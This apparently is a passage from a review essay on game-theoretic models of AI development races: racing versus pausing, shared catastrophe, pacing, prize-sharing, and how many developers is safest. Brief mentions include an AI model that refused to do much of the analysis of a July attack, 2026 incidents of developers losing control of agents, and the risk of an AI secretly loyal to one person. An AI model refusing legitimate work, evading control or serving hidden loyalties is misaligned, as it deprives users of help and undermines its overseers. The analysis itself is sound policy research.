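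They illustrate this with the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 missiles to the Soviets' four. The example shows how a false belief about a rival can cause haste, but it is weaker evidence about safety, because building more missiles does not mean building them less carefully.

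At the end of 2026 the best public AI models performed almost equally well, and their scores were public. In the original model of the race, no situation is more dangerous. When the model includes luck, the situation is that dangerous only if a small lead almost guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a small lead to matter little early in a technology's development and to matter more as success comes within reach. They think this happened with the atomic bomb, as estimates of how much uranium it needed became more precise.

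Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous when the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's. This seems to contradict the two-developer game, in which extra risk from a second racer encourages restraint. The results differ because their model takes a weighted average of the two states' safety, whereas the two-developer game adds the second racer's risk to the first's. In a weighted average, counting the loser more means counting the winner less, so each state benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer of them.

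### When does the dilemma become a coordination problem?

Abraham and colleagues, at RAND, asked when a shared danger would change the type of game. In their model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated path to AGI, and one of them is certain to build it. The first to build it gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same path, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by c, which represents the total danger from misuse, loss of control or war.

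Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 20 percent. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50 to 80 percent. Being first is worth 8 more than being second, so the gain is 0.3 × 8, or 2.4. If c is 2, a country gains by accelerating, and the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, a country loses by accelerating when the other stays on the normal path, and they have a coordination problem, or assurance game. In general, the dilemma exists when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c.

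However, a country whose rival has already accelerated gains the same 2.4 by following, because its chance of being first rises from 20 to 50 percent. Following doesn't increase its loss, since both countries already bear c, so it should accelerate even if c is a thousand. This is the two-developer game with q equal to p, and it is why mutual acceleration is always an equilibrium in the RAND model.

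Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second accelerating country increased the danger. If following raised the loss from 3 to 6, the second country would gain 2.4 but lose a further 3, so it would do better to stay on the normal path. They also examine countries that choose repeatedly and can react to each other. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, extends a race model to risks that accumulate and finds that such risks could create conditions for cooperation.

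### Four strategic worlds

Roussel and colleagues combined several of these ideas in a model of two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, competing to build superintelligence. Each state either races or pauses. If a state races and wins, its system has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while pausing removes that risk. In a catastrophe, each state loses C, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. The model also includes the gap between the states, the size of the winner's advantage and the amount of luck.

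The combinations produce four "strategic worlds":

- In *Safe Harmony*, both states pause.
- In *Preemption*, both race.
- In *Trust*, the states are in an assurance game.
- In *Subversion*, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

When the states are evenly matched, the winner takes the whole prize and luck plays little part, the formulas give a cooperation threshold of C = 1.6 and a unilateral threshold of C = 8.9. The states are in Preemption below 1.6, in Trust between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony above 8.9. The unilateral threshold exists because a state that pauses still has an 18 percent chance of beating a racer and building a safe system. A lone racer therefore causes a catastrophe 12 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent when both states race.

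Subversion requires one state to be ahead of the other. Suppose the frontrunner's lead is slightly larger than the boost a state gets from racing. If both pause, the laggard has a 12 percent chance of winning. If it races alone, its chance rises to 38 percent, and the risk of catastrophe is still only about 6 percent, because the careful frontrunner will probably win. The laggard therefore gains from racing if C is below about 3.6. The frontrunner, which is likely to win anyway, prefers to pause if C is above about 1.4. Between those values, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard takes advantage by racing.

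Some proposals call for the leading developer to slow down and hope that others will follow. Given this result, the leader might be right to slow down and still find that nobody follows. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, suggests that the worry is greatest when a laggard is very hostile to the leader and close enough to have a real chance. In the model, such a laggard cuts corners. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or far behind, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

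Roussel and colleagues call their pause a moratorium, but in their formulas one state still wins when both pause, so the pause is closer to careful development than to a ban. Because there is still a winner, fear of losing raises the cooperation threshold, unlike in the two-developer game. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the threshold drops from 1.6 to about 0.8.

### Is the 15 percent risk justified?

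The assumed 15 percent chance of catastrophe has a weak basis. Roussel and colleagues support it with expert surveys, including the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, in which between 38 and 51 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of a very bad outcome. Those percentages measure how many researchers hold that view, not how likely the outcome is. The surveys also did not measure how much likelier a catastrophe becomes if a state races instead of pausing, which is the estimate required for the model. Some of the risk that researchers had in mind might remain after a pause, but in the model that remaining risk is zero.

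The 15 percent also does two jobs. It sets both the danger of racing and the speed that a state gains by racing, so anyone who lowers the danger also lowers the temptation. There is no clear reason why the two should be equal. A shortcut might save a great deal of time and add little risk, or the reverse. Separating them changes the results considerably for evenly matched states:

| Assumption | Cooperation threshold (C) | Unilateral threshold (C) |
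|---|---|---|
| 15% risk, as Roussel and colleagues assume | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 5% risk, with the speed gain cut in proportion | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 5% risk, with the original speed gain | 6.8 | 32 |

If racing is three times safer than Roussel and colleagues assume but just as fast, a catastrophe has to be more than four times as bad before a mutual pause becomes stable. This does not refute their main claim, since many people would rate the harm of human extinction far above 6.8, but it means we cannot tell from the model whether a mutual pause would be stable in the real world.

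They also argue that governments increasingly recognise the cost of losing control, and cite the expert warnings of 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI that October and the British safety summit that November. These events show growing concern, but political concern can fade, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### What decides the answer?

Across these models, a shared catastrophe can remove the incentive to race, depending partly on how much worse the catastrophe would be than losing. A company that expects to survive in second place has much more to fear from a disaster than from defeat. A government that regards a rival's victory as almost as bad as extinction will take nearly any risk to prevent it, and telling that government how terrible the disaster would be will not change its mind unless it also comes to see defeat as survivable.

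The incentive to race also depends on how much risk a second racer adds. If it adds none, developers can cooperate only while each thinks the others might cooperate too. Once one rival is certain to race, all the others will race as well. If a second racer adds a lot of risk, a developer can have a selfish reason to hold back even when it doesn't trust any rival to do the same.

Two developers that use similar methods might build the same flaw into their systems, in which case the second adds little danger. They might instead make different mistakes, in which case the risks come closer to adding up. Competition may also leave each of them less time for testing. The incidents of 2026 involved agents from several companies, which suggests that more than one developer can lose control of its systems. But we cannot infer from them whether a second racer would raise the chance of a worldwide disaster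 from 10 percent to 11 percent or to 19 percent. In the two-developer game, the unilateral threshold is 44.5 if the chance rises to 11 percent and 4.5 if it rises to 19 percent.

The answer also depends on how far the race is winner-takes-all. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that the first superintelligence could defeat or prevent any later one, so only the winner's system can cause a disaster. It notes that if a loser's system could cause one too, pausing could become the only equilibrium over a wide range of probabilities. The strongest version of the winner-takes-all claim therefore weakens the case for holding back, because it makes coming first more valuable and a loser's recklessness less of a threat to everyone else.

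## Can rivals who watch each other stop in time?

In the two-developer game, each developer chose once, without knowing what the other would do. Real developers can change course at any time, and they see at least part of what their rivals are doing. Researchers in economics and finance have therefore modelled races that unfold over time, but they disagree about how these races end. In one model, nobody slows down, however terrible the shared catastrophe would be, while in another, rivals who can see each other stop will both stop.

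### Why a bigger disaster might not slow anyone down

David Tan, a finance researcher, presents the pessimistic model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two players race to deploy AGI. The race ends when one player deploys and becomes the leader, leaving the other as the follower. More time for safety research makes the AGI more likely to be safe, but a player who waits may lose the race.

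Suppose a safe AGI is worth 20 to the leader and nothing to the follower, deploying it costs 10, and an unsafe AGI costs each player 100. At the moment of decision, the AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. The leader has an 80 percent chance of gaining 20, which is worth 16.
2. It also has a 20 percent chance of losing 100, which costs it 20 on average, and it pays 10 to deploy. Its expected payoff is 16 − 20 − 10, or −14.
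3. The follower gains nothing and pays nothing to deploy, but it has the same 20 percent chance of losing 100. Its expected payoff is −20.
4. Leading is better than following by 6, so each player wants to deploy first.
5. If the disaster cost 1,000 instead, the leader would expect −194 and the follower −200. Leading would still be better by 6.

Let V be the value of a safe AGI, π the chance that it is safe, D the loss to each player from a disaster, I the cost of deployment and S the follower's share of the value. The leader's expected payoff is (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is SπV − (1 − π)D. The difference is (1 − 2S)πV − I. D cancels out because both players face the same expected loss from a disaster, and Tan calls this the cancellation effect. However large D is, a player prefers to deploy first once V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), which is 12.5 in the example.

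However, deploying is better than getting nothing only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π), which is 37.5 in the example. Tan calls the range between the two values the "suicide region", because both players rush to deploy an AGI that they expect to leave them worse off. A worse disaster makes this region larger: if D is 1,000, it stretches from 12.5 to 262.5.

He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first strike can normally expect to survive, so the destruction a nuclear war would cause is a reason to wait. The Lowy Institute published a shorter version of the argument, which applies it to the United States and China. Both governments may understand that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. Since waiting would protect neither, mutually assured destruction is "no longer a deterrent".

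Fear of disaster can even speed up the race if a player trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 percent chance. It would then expect deploying first to lower the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth 10 when D is 100. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even a nearly worthless AGI. If both players think this way, greater fear of disaster leads them to deploy sooner.

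Tan also expects little from a "warning shot", a limited disaster that alerts everyone to the danger. It would raise the players' estimates of D, which has no effect on their choice. But it could also make them less confident that their AGI would be safe, which delays deployment in his formula. If π fell from 80 to 40 percent, the value at which they deploy would double from 12.5 to 25. They would wait only because the prize had become less certain, not because they feared ruin.

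### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they leave everyone's payoffs unchanged. He would instead change the payoffs, for example through private liability, a penalty that only the leader pays and that therefore does not cancel out. Before deploying, a player would have to set money aside, for example in an escrow account, and would lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate.

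A penalty of 2D would make the leader as cautious as someone who counted both players' losses. In the example, such a person would wait until V reached 62.5. Tan acknowledges that nobody could set aside twice the cost of global ruin, so he sees the full penalty as realistic only for smaller disasters and a partial one as better than none. In his formula, the player pays the penalty only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe, but in his description the player loses the money either way. If the loss were certain, a deposit of 40 would have the same effect in the example as a penalty of 200.

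His other remedy is to share the prize. If the follower received 40 percent of the value, the players in the example would also wait until V reached 62.5. If D were 1,000, the follower would need 49 percent, almost an equal share. An equal split would remove any reason to be first. But a leader with power over everyone else might not honour the promise, so prize-sharing would be least reliable in the most extreme winner-takes-all scenarios.

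Monitoring a rival helps only for part of the race. While a player can confirm that its rival is far from deploying, it can take its time over safety. But near the end, a player who sees that its rival is about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with sharing the prize.

### Why rivals who see each other might stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two firms advance their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. A disaster would end both firms' profits permanently. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that disaster strikes, given that it has not struck yet. It depends on how advanced the leading firm is, and it drops to zero once both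 firms have stopped.

A firm that is deciding whether to continue compares two rates. Suppose further progress would raise its profits at a rate of 30 percent a year if its rival stood still. When the hazard rate is 20 percent a year, the extra profit is worth the risk. When the hazard rate reaches 30 percent, it no longer is. At that point two firms that see each other's decisions immediately would reason as follows:

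1. If firm A stops, firm B sees this and knows that A's technology will stay where it is.
2. Firm B would now lose more from the added risk than it would gain in profit, so it stops too.
3. Firm A can work this out beforehand, so it knows that stopping will make B stop.
4. Both firms are better off stopping together than racing on, so A stops.

In equilibrium, the firms never continue past this point, and in some equilibria they stop earlier. Competition still makes them continue longer than a single firm would. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which firms compete for shares of a growing market. With one set of their numbers, and time measured in years, a firm whose rival never started would stop after 1.9 years, while two equal rivals could continue for up to 3.5.

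Firms that count only their own profits may rationally stop far too late for everyone else. Suppose the hazard rate starts at 2 percent a year and grows by half every year, while progress still raises profits by 30 percent a year. The firms then stop after about 6.7 years, when the cumulative chance of disaster has reached 50 percent.

The result also assumes that stopping is permanent and ends the danger. If firms could restart, each might race past the stopping point because it expected the other to resume, or the threat of a restart could persuade both to stop earlier. If existing systems stayed dangerous after development ended, a firm would care about how fast the hazard was growing rather than how high it was. Even a severe hazard would not stop the race if it were constant, because the firms would face it whether or not they stopped.

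### What slow news and low trust do

Suppose a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. Whoever stops first then falls behind while the other continues, and both remain exposed to disaster. If the average delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium in which disaster is certain to come eventually.

The critical delay, beyond which firms learn of a rival's stop too late, varies widely. It equals (λ − α + β) / (rα), where α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, λ is a constant hazard rate and r is the rate at which the firm discounts future profits. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α is 0.5, β is 0.25, λ is 1 and r is 0.1, so the critical delay is 15 years. But if α stays at 0.5 while β is 0.05, λ is 0.55 and r is 0.5, it is less than five months. Impatient firms that do each other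 little harm need to learn of a stop quickly, especially when the hazard is only slightly greater than the gain from progress.

Even when news travels fast enough, each firm would rather stop second, so the firms may try to outlast each other beyond the original stopping point. Fudenberg and Koh show that this overshoot becomes very small as detection gets faster.

Distrust is more damaging. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be of a type that never stops under any circumstances. With the numbers that gave a critical delay of 15 years, and an average delay of two years, the outcome depends on trust in this way:

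| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | What can happen between two willing firms |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | They always race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | They may stop together at once or race until disaster |
| Above 17% | The chance that they race until disaster falls rapidly as trust grows |

If each firm sees a 50 percent chance that the other is willing to stop, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most 4 percent. These levels of trust seem easy to reach because the example assumes a hazard rate (λ) of 1, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster within a year. When the danger is that great, even a small chance of ending it is worth taking a risk. If λ were 0.55 and r were 0.3, firms would always race below 79 percent trust, and no amount of trust would make either willing to stop first.

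A modest improvement in monitoring can also make matters worse, even where a large one would help. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, suppose each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that the other is willing to stop. If a firm takes more than about 2.3 years on average to learn whether the other has stopped, they can still stop simultaneously. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they always race to disaster, because each loses little by continuing until it can check whether the other has really stopped. Below seven months, a firm can risk stopping first, since a willing rival will follow before much harm is done.

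### Keeping pace with safety

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can slow down, pause and resume. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed. Neither firm is at risk while the leader stays at or below the threshold. Once the leader passes it, both firms are in danger, and pausing does not remove the danger until the threshold catches up.

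Pacing means slowing capability gains so that safety work keeps up. In the model, two firms pace by advancing together at speed g, exactly on the threshold. If they race instead, their profits grow at a rate of α − β rather than g(α − β). Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to their profit growth, but it also brings the hazard.

The hazard can increase as the firms get further ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh therefore convert it into an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give racing the same value as the changing hazard does. Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β). If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.10, the cutoff is 5 percent a year.

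Past this cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium, but racing can still be one too, so the firms may not pace. If a firm's rival will race regardless, slowing down won't lead to joint pacing. The firm would suffer from the rival's progress either way and would lose some of its own growth, which is worth α rather than α − β. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 10 percent a year if α is 0.20 and β is 0.10.

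| Effective hazard in this example | Is joint racing an equilibrium? | Is joint pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Yes | No |
| 5% to 10% a year | Yes | Yes |
| Above 10% a year | No | Yes |

Between the cutoffs, the firms are much like players in an assurance game. They can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other breaks away. Greater danger makes this restraint easier to sustain, which is almost the reverse of Tan's result.

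Faster safety research also helps. If the hazard above the threshold is constant and g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs in the example fall from 5 and 10 percent to 2 and 4 percent. When capabilities start far beyond the safety threshold, firms would give up so much by waiting for safety to catch up that they may race, even if they would have paced from a better starting point.

An effective hazard of 5 percent a year is high compared with Evan Hubinger's lower bound of a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade, which is about 1 percent a year if spread evenly. The cutoff could be much higher for an industry that expects racing to pay well, reaching 20 percent if α − β were 0.40. Companies that cared only about profit might therefore race at levels of risk that everyone else would find unacceptable. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also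 counted the harm to society.

The most profitable form of cooperation is also not always the safest. For some parameter values, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which both firms do better by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

### Why hidden models make pacing harder

A firm can secretly race while appearing to keep its promise to pace. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case where a rival sees a new model only when its developer deploys it, after a fixed lag. A cheating firm can then race unobserved for the length of the lag. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing, the cheating firm has a lead that it never has to give up. If g is 0.5 and the lag is one year, this lead equals half a year of progress at full speed.

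Between the two cutoffs, pacing can therefore survive only if the lag is short enough. The limit can be worked out for the example with cutoffs of 5 and 10 percent, assuming a constant hazard above the safety threshold and a discount rate of 15 percent:

| Hazard rate | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 5.1% a year | 2.4 months |
| 5.5% a year | 1 year |
| 7% a year | 4.7 years |
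| 10% a year or more | Any lag |

Secrecy matters most when pacing is only slightly better than racing, because even a small hidden lead is then worth the risk. If pacing's advantage is below 5 percent, it fails however quickly rivals detect each other's moves. Racing remains an equilibrium at every detection lag, so openness can make pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

The problem is practical because Anthropic and OpenAI have powerful models that they have not released. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, perhaps through an evaluator such as METR working inside the company. METR's 2026 visit to Anthropic was a step toward this, but rivals could not see the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

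### Would a rival follow, and what would second place be worth?

Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh mainly because they expect different things to happen when a player waits. Tan assumes that the rival deploys anyway, with the same chance of disaster, so waiting doesn't reduce the danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, the rival sees the player stop and stops too, which ends the danger.

Changing this assumption changes the answer in Tan's example. Deploying first is worth −14 and following is worth −20, but if neither player deployed, each would get zero. A player that expected its rival to hold back as long as it did would not deploy until V reached 37.5. This threshold rises with D, so the size of the disaster would matter again, as it does in the model by Roussel and colleagues.

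Tan defends his assumption by saying that he is describing a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is a given. He regards the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues as describing the time before the race, when players can still choose whether to cooperate. The distinction is reasonable, but it leaves the most important question outside his model. People who propose a slowdown want to know whether a rival would respond to a stop by stopping too.

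The papers also differ on what the second-placed player keeps. Tan expects it to keep almost nothing and, if it is a state, to lose its sovereignty. For Fudenberg and Koh, it earns lower profits but stays in business. A firm can risk stopping first if the worst result is a few months of lost sales, but a government that expected to lose its independence would want far stronger evidence that its rival would stop too. However, a better second place would not restore the deterrent effect of disaster in Tan's model, because D cancels whatever share the follower receives. It would only make players wait for a more valuable AGI.

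For companies, the evidence fits Fudenberg and Koh's view of second place better, since several firms were selling models of similar ability in 2026. Tan's view is closer to how a government might see a rival nearing a decisive strategic advantage. American and Chinese AI development accelerated in 2024 and 2025 despite growing warnings, which Tan considers consistent with his result. But the acceleration is equally consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's models, in which firms race if the hazard is low, if they distrust each other or if they cannot see each other stop.

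### How people and language models play a race game

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, provides some evidence on how players respond to one another. People recruited online played the track game in pairs. In this game, unsafe steps are faster but riskier than safe ones, and players saw what the other had done after every round. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

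Unsafe choices also earned more in each round. Against a safe opponent, an unsafe choice earned 2.4 and a safe one earned 1. Against an unsafe opponent, they earned 2 and 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The prize was 100, and the winner's chance of a setback depended on how often they had made unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent.

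In a planned comparison of the 60 and 90 percent versions, Domingos and Han found no significant difference in how often people chose unsafe. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either. The first result is surprising because theory suggests the extra risk should matter a great deal. *Humans Are More Diverse*, an August 2026 study of language models playing the same game, reconstructs Domingos and Han's evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread through a population. At the model's main setting, unsafe choices fall from 98 percent to 2 percent between the two versions.

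The opponent's last move was a better predictor. For players who were level and had just chosen safe, the odds of choosing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen unsafe. Evidence that falling behind encourages recklessness was weaker. After both players had chosen safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead, but this result was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. Domingos and Han did not plan these analyses in advance and warn that the results do not establish cause and effect.

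Language models played very differently from one another. *Humans Are More Diverse* compares 420 sequences of play by seven models with 340 by people. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54 percent, but its individual games showed a different mix of patterns from people's.

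The models were also easy to steer. In those tested with six descriptions of a company executive, switching from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points. The two OpenAI nano models also raced in groups of three to five, and neither made unsafe choices steadily more often as the groups grew. That comparison is hard to interpret because the payoffs changed with group size.

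It is unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. The seven models may have done better, but their sensible-looking moves don't prove it. The game results are therefore weak evidence about how AI agents would behave if companies let them make strategic decisions.

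In both studies only a winner could suffer the setback, so nobody could protect a rival by being careful. Tan's cancellation effect requires a loss that both players share, so people's indifference between a 60 and a 90 percent risk is not evidence for it. The game is not a good test of *Racing to Ruin* either. Players saw each other's moves perfectly, as Fudenberg and Koh require, but a safe choice only slowed a player down, and no one could end the race by stopping. To test the disagreement, experimenters would have to make the setback harm both players, let them stop, and vary how quickly each learns that the other has stopped.

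## Is one developer safer than several?

Fewer developers would mean fewer chances for a catastrophic mistake, and perhaps less reason to hurry. But a lone developer would have no rival able to notice its errors or resist its power. Whether one is safer than several therefore depends partly on whether a single winner is more dangerous than several developers who could each make a fatal mistake.

### Counting the chances

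Suppose each developer has a 5 percent chance of causing a worldwide disaster, and one disaster is enough to ruin everyone. If their errors are independent, the chance that none of n developers causes a disaster is 0.95^n, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^n. The result is very different if the developers share the same flaws:

| Number of developers | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors | Identical errors |
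|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 9% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 14% | 5% |

In the middle column, there is a 4 percent chance that all the developers share a flaw, and each also has about a 1 percent chance of making a fatal error of its own. Correlation lowers the chance of at least one disaster because the errors tend to happen together. If the errors are identical, adding developers does not increase the danger.

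The table assumes that every developer gets exactly one chance to err. If the first successful system could block all later ones, only the winner's error would matter, and extra competitors would increase the risk only by making one another hurry. A lone developer that built ten generations of AI, each with an independent 5 percent risk, would face the same 40 percent risk as ten developers that each built one. Merging companies therefore helps only if the merged company builds fewer risky systems or builds them more carefully.

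### The most optimistic developer decides

Having more developers can be dangerous even if none of them wants a prize. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who care only about the common good and can each go ahead with a project alone. Each estimates the project's value, and the estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. The average may be about right, but the highest estimate is probably too high, and whoever made it goes ahead.

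For example, suppose releasing an AI system would do harm, with a true value of −1, and each developer independently estimates that value with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. A single developer has a 16 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the release would do good. The chance that at least one developer makes this mistake is about 50 percent with four developers and 82 percent with ten.

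Many people could have taken wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a few for hunting, expecting them to do little harm, and rabbits became a major pest there.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position share their information, or demand stronger evidence when more people could act. In one of their examples, each of two people should act only if their own estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. The essay *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* similarly argues that people can avoid the curse if they allow for their own fallibility. Another reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their remedy. That is a fair objection to a general rule against acting alone, but it is less persuasive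 for a mistake that nobody could reverse.

AI developers also want to win, which gives them a motive to believe their systems are safe. If they all relied on the same misleading tests, they could all be too optimistic at once. A commenter on *AI and the probability of conflict* imagines everybody dying because every developer shares one mistaken belief about what happens as AI systems become more powerful. Having fewer developers would not prevent a mistake that they all share.

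### Weakest link or best shot?

Economists call something a public good if everyone can benefit from it without reducing anyone else's benefit. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that companies may provide too little safety because each pays the full cost of its own precautions but shares the benefit with the whole world. Each company is therefore tempted to rely on everyone else's precautions.

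*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two cases in which the amount of a public good depends on a single contribution rather than on the total effort. Under a weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines the result. If every household on an island builds one stretch of a flood wall, the wall protects the island only up to the height of its lowest stretch. Under a best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for a cure and one success is enough.

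AI safety involves both weakest-link and best-shot problems. If any developer could cause a worldwide disaster, preventing one is a weakest-link problem, because a single reckless developer is enough to cause it, however careful the others are. Finding a reliable way to make AI behave as intended is closer to a best-shot problem, since one developer could find it and publish it for the rest. With more developers, the most careless is probably more careless and the most inventive more inventive. However, a discovery protects everyone only if the most careless developer also uses it. Blomquist and colleagues add that safety methods can also make AI more capable, which gives developers and governments a reason not to share them.

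In theory, people are less tempted to leave the work to others under a weakest-link rule, because nobody else can make up for a low stretch of wall. Experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly supported this prediction. But the islanders were not competing for a prize, and competition makes the outlook much worse in Polborn's model, where the most reckless developer sets the risk for everyone.

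Polborn finds that a lone developer is safer than two rivals, but that adding more rivals can then make each of them less reckless. When one of n equal rivals slightly loosens its restrictions, its chance of winning rises by an amount proportional to (n − 1)/n², which is 0.25 for two rivals, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. In a larger group, a small improvement is less likely to decide who wins, while a catastrophe is just as bad. Two is therefore the most dangerous number of developers when the prize is small compared with the catastrophe. But Polborn assumes that all developers face the same unknown danger point, as if their errors were identical, so an extra developer never adds a new way to fail.

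### Does a crowded market take less care?

Polborn and two colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about large groups in a later model. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume the following:

- Firms expect an enormous reward for being first to build AGI.
- AGI could cause a shared catastrophe.
- Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

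If more firms share the same total industry resources, each firm spends a larger proportion on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Similarly, five teams were more dangerous than two in the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled.

When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms still race, much like the players in Tan's "suicide region". Wioletta Dziuda notes in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that dropping out would not protect a firm from a catastrophe.

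The critical number also matters for policies that restrict computing power. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because they can do more safety work, but it makes AGI more dangerous when there are more firms than that. A limit on chips could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a market with only a few developers.

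*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) shows that if every developer brings its own hazard, each may become more careful as the number of developers rises, devoting less of its computing power to advancing AI. In Gan's numerical cases, the total risk still rises because the additional sources of danger outweigh the additional care.

Gan also estimates how much three developers could gain from a common rule limiting the share of computing power they devote to making AI more capable. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the developers race, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Under the rule, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. The racing figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project,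 not from measurements, so the size of the improvement is only illustrative.

The number of developers would matter much less if none could get ahead. In Gan's model, if developers immediately publish everything they learn about making AI more capable, they slow down to the same pace as under the common rule. Real developers publish late and withhold a lot, and anything they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

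All these results come from theory. Economists have not observed how safety changes with the number of frontier developers, and Polborn's two models show how much the answer can depend on the assumptions.

### The case for several developers

When OpenAI was founded in December 2015, Sam Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that many AI systems would probably work to stop the occasional bad actor, much as most people help contain a dangerous few. On this view, having several developers is a safeguard.

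One company's AI could check another's work. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner. This method relies on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) also discusses "Scientist AI", proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. This system would explain and predict but not pursue goals of its own, and it could screen the actions of other AI systems, whoever built them. A single developer could use both methods, but a checker from another company would be less likely to have the same blind spots.

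Varied designs also give people alternatives when one system fails them. Hugging Face, for example, turned to a Chinese model after Anthropic's refused to do much of the analysis of the July attack.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson make a broader case for several developers in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Rivals have the expertise and the motive to expose one another's malpractice. They may also compete to look responsible, for example by publishing safety research. Hadshar and Davidson worry most about how much power a lone project would have. It could keep its best systems to itself, since no competitor would force it to sell them. It could also more easily build an AI secretly loyal to one person, because fewer outsiders would be able to detect the loyalty. They think merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good, though they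 stress how uncertain they are.

Owen Cotton-Barratt raised similar fears about centralised power in *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided 2024 essay. He acknowledged that having several developers might make it harder to coordinate on high safety standards.

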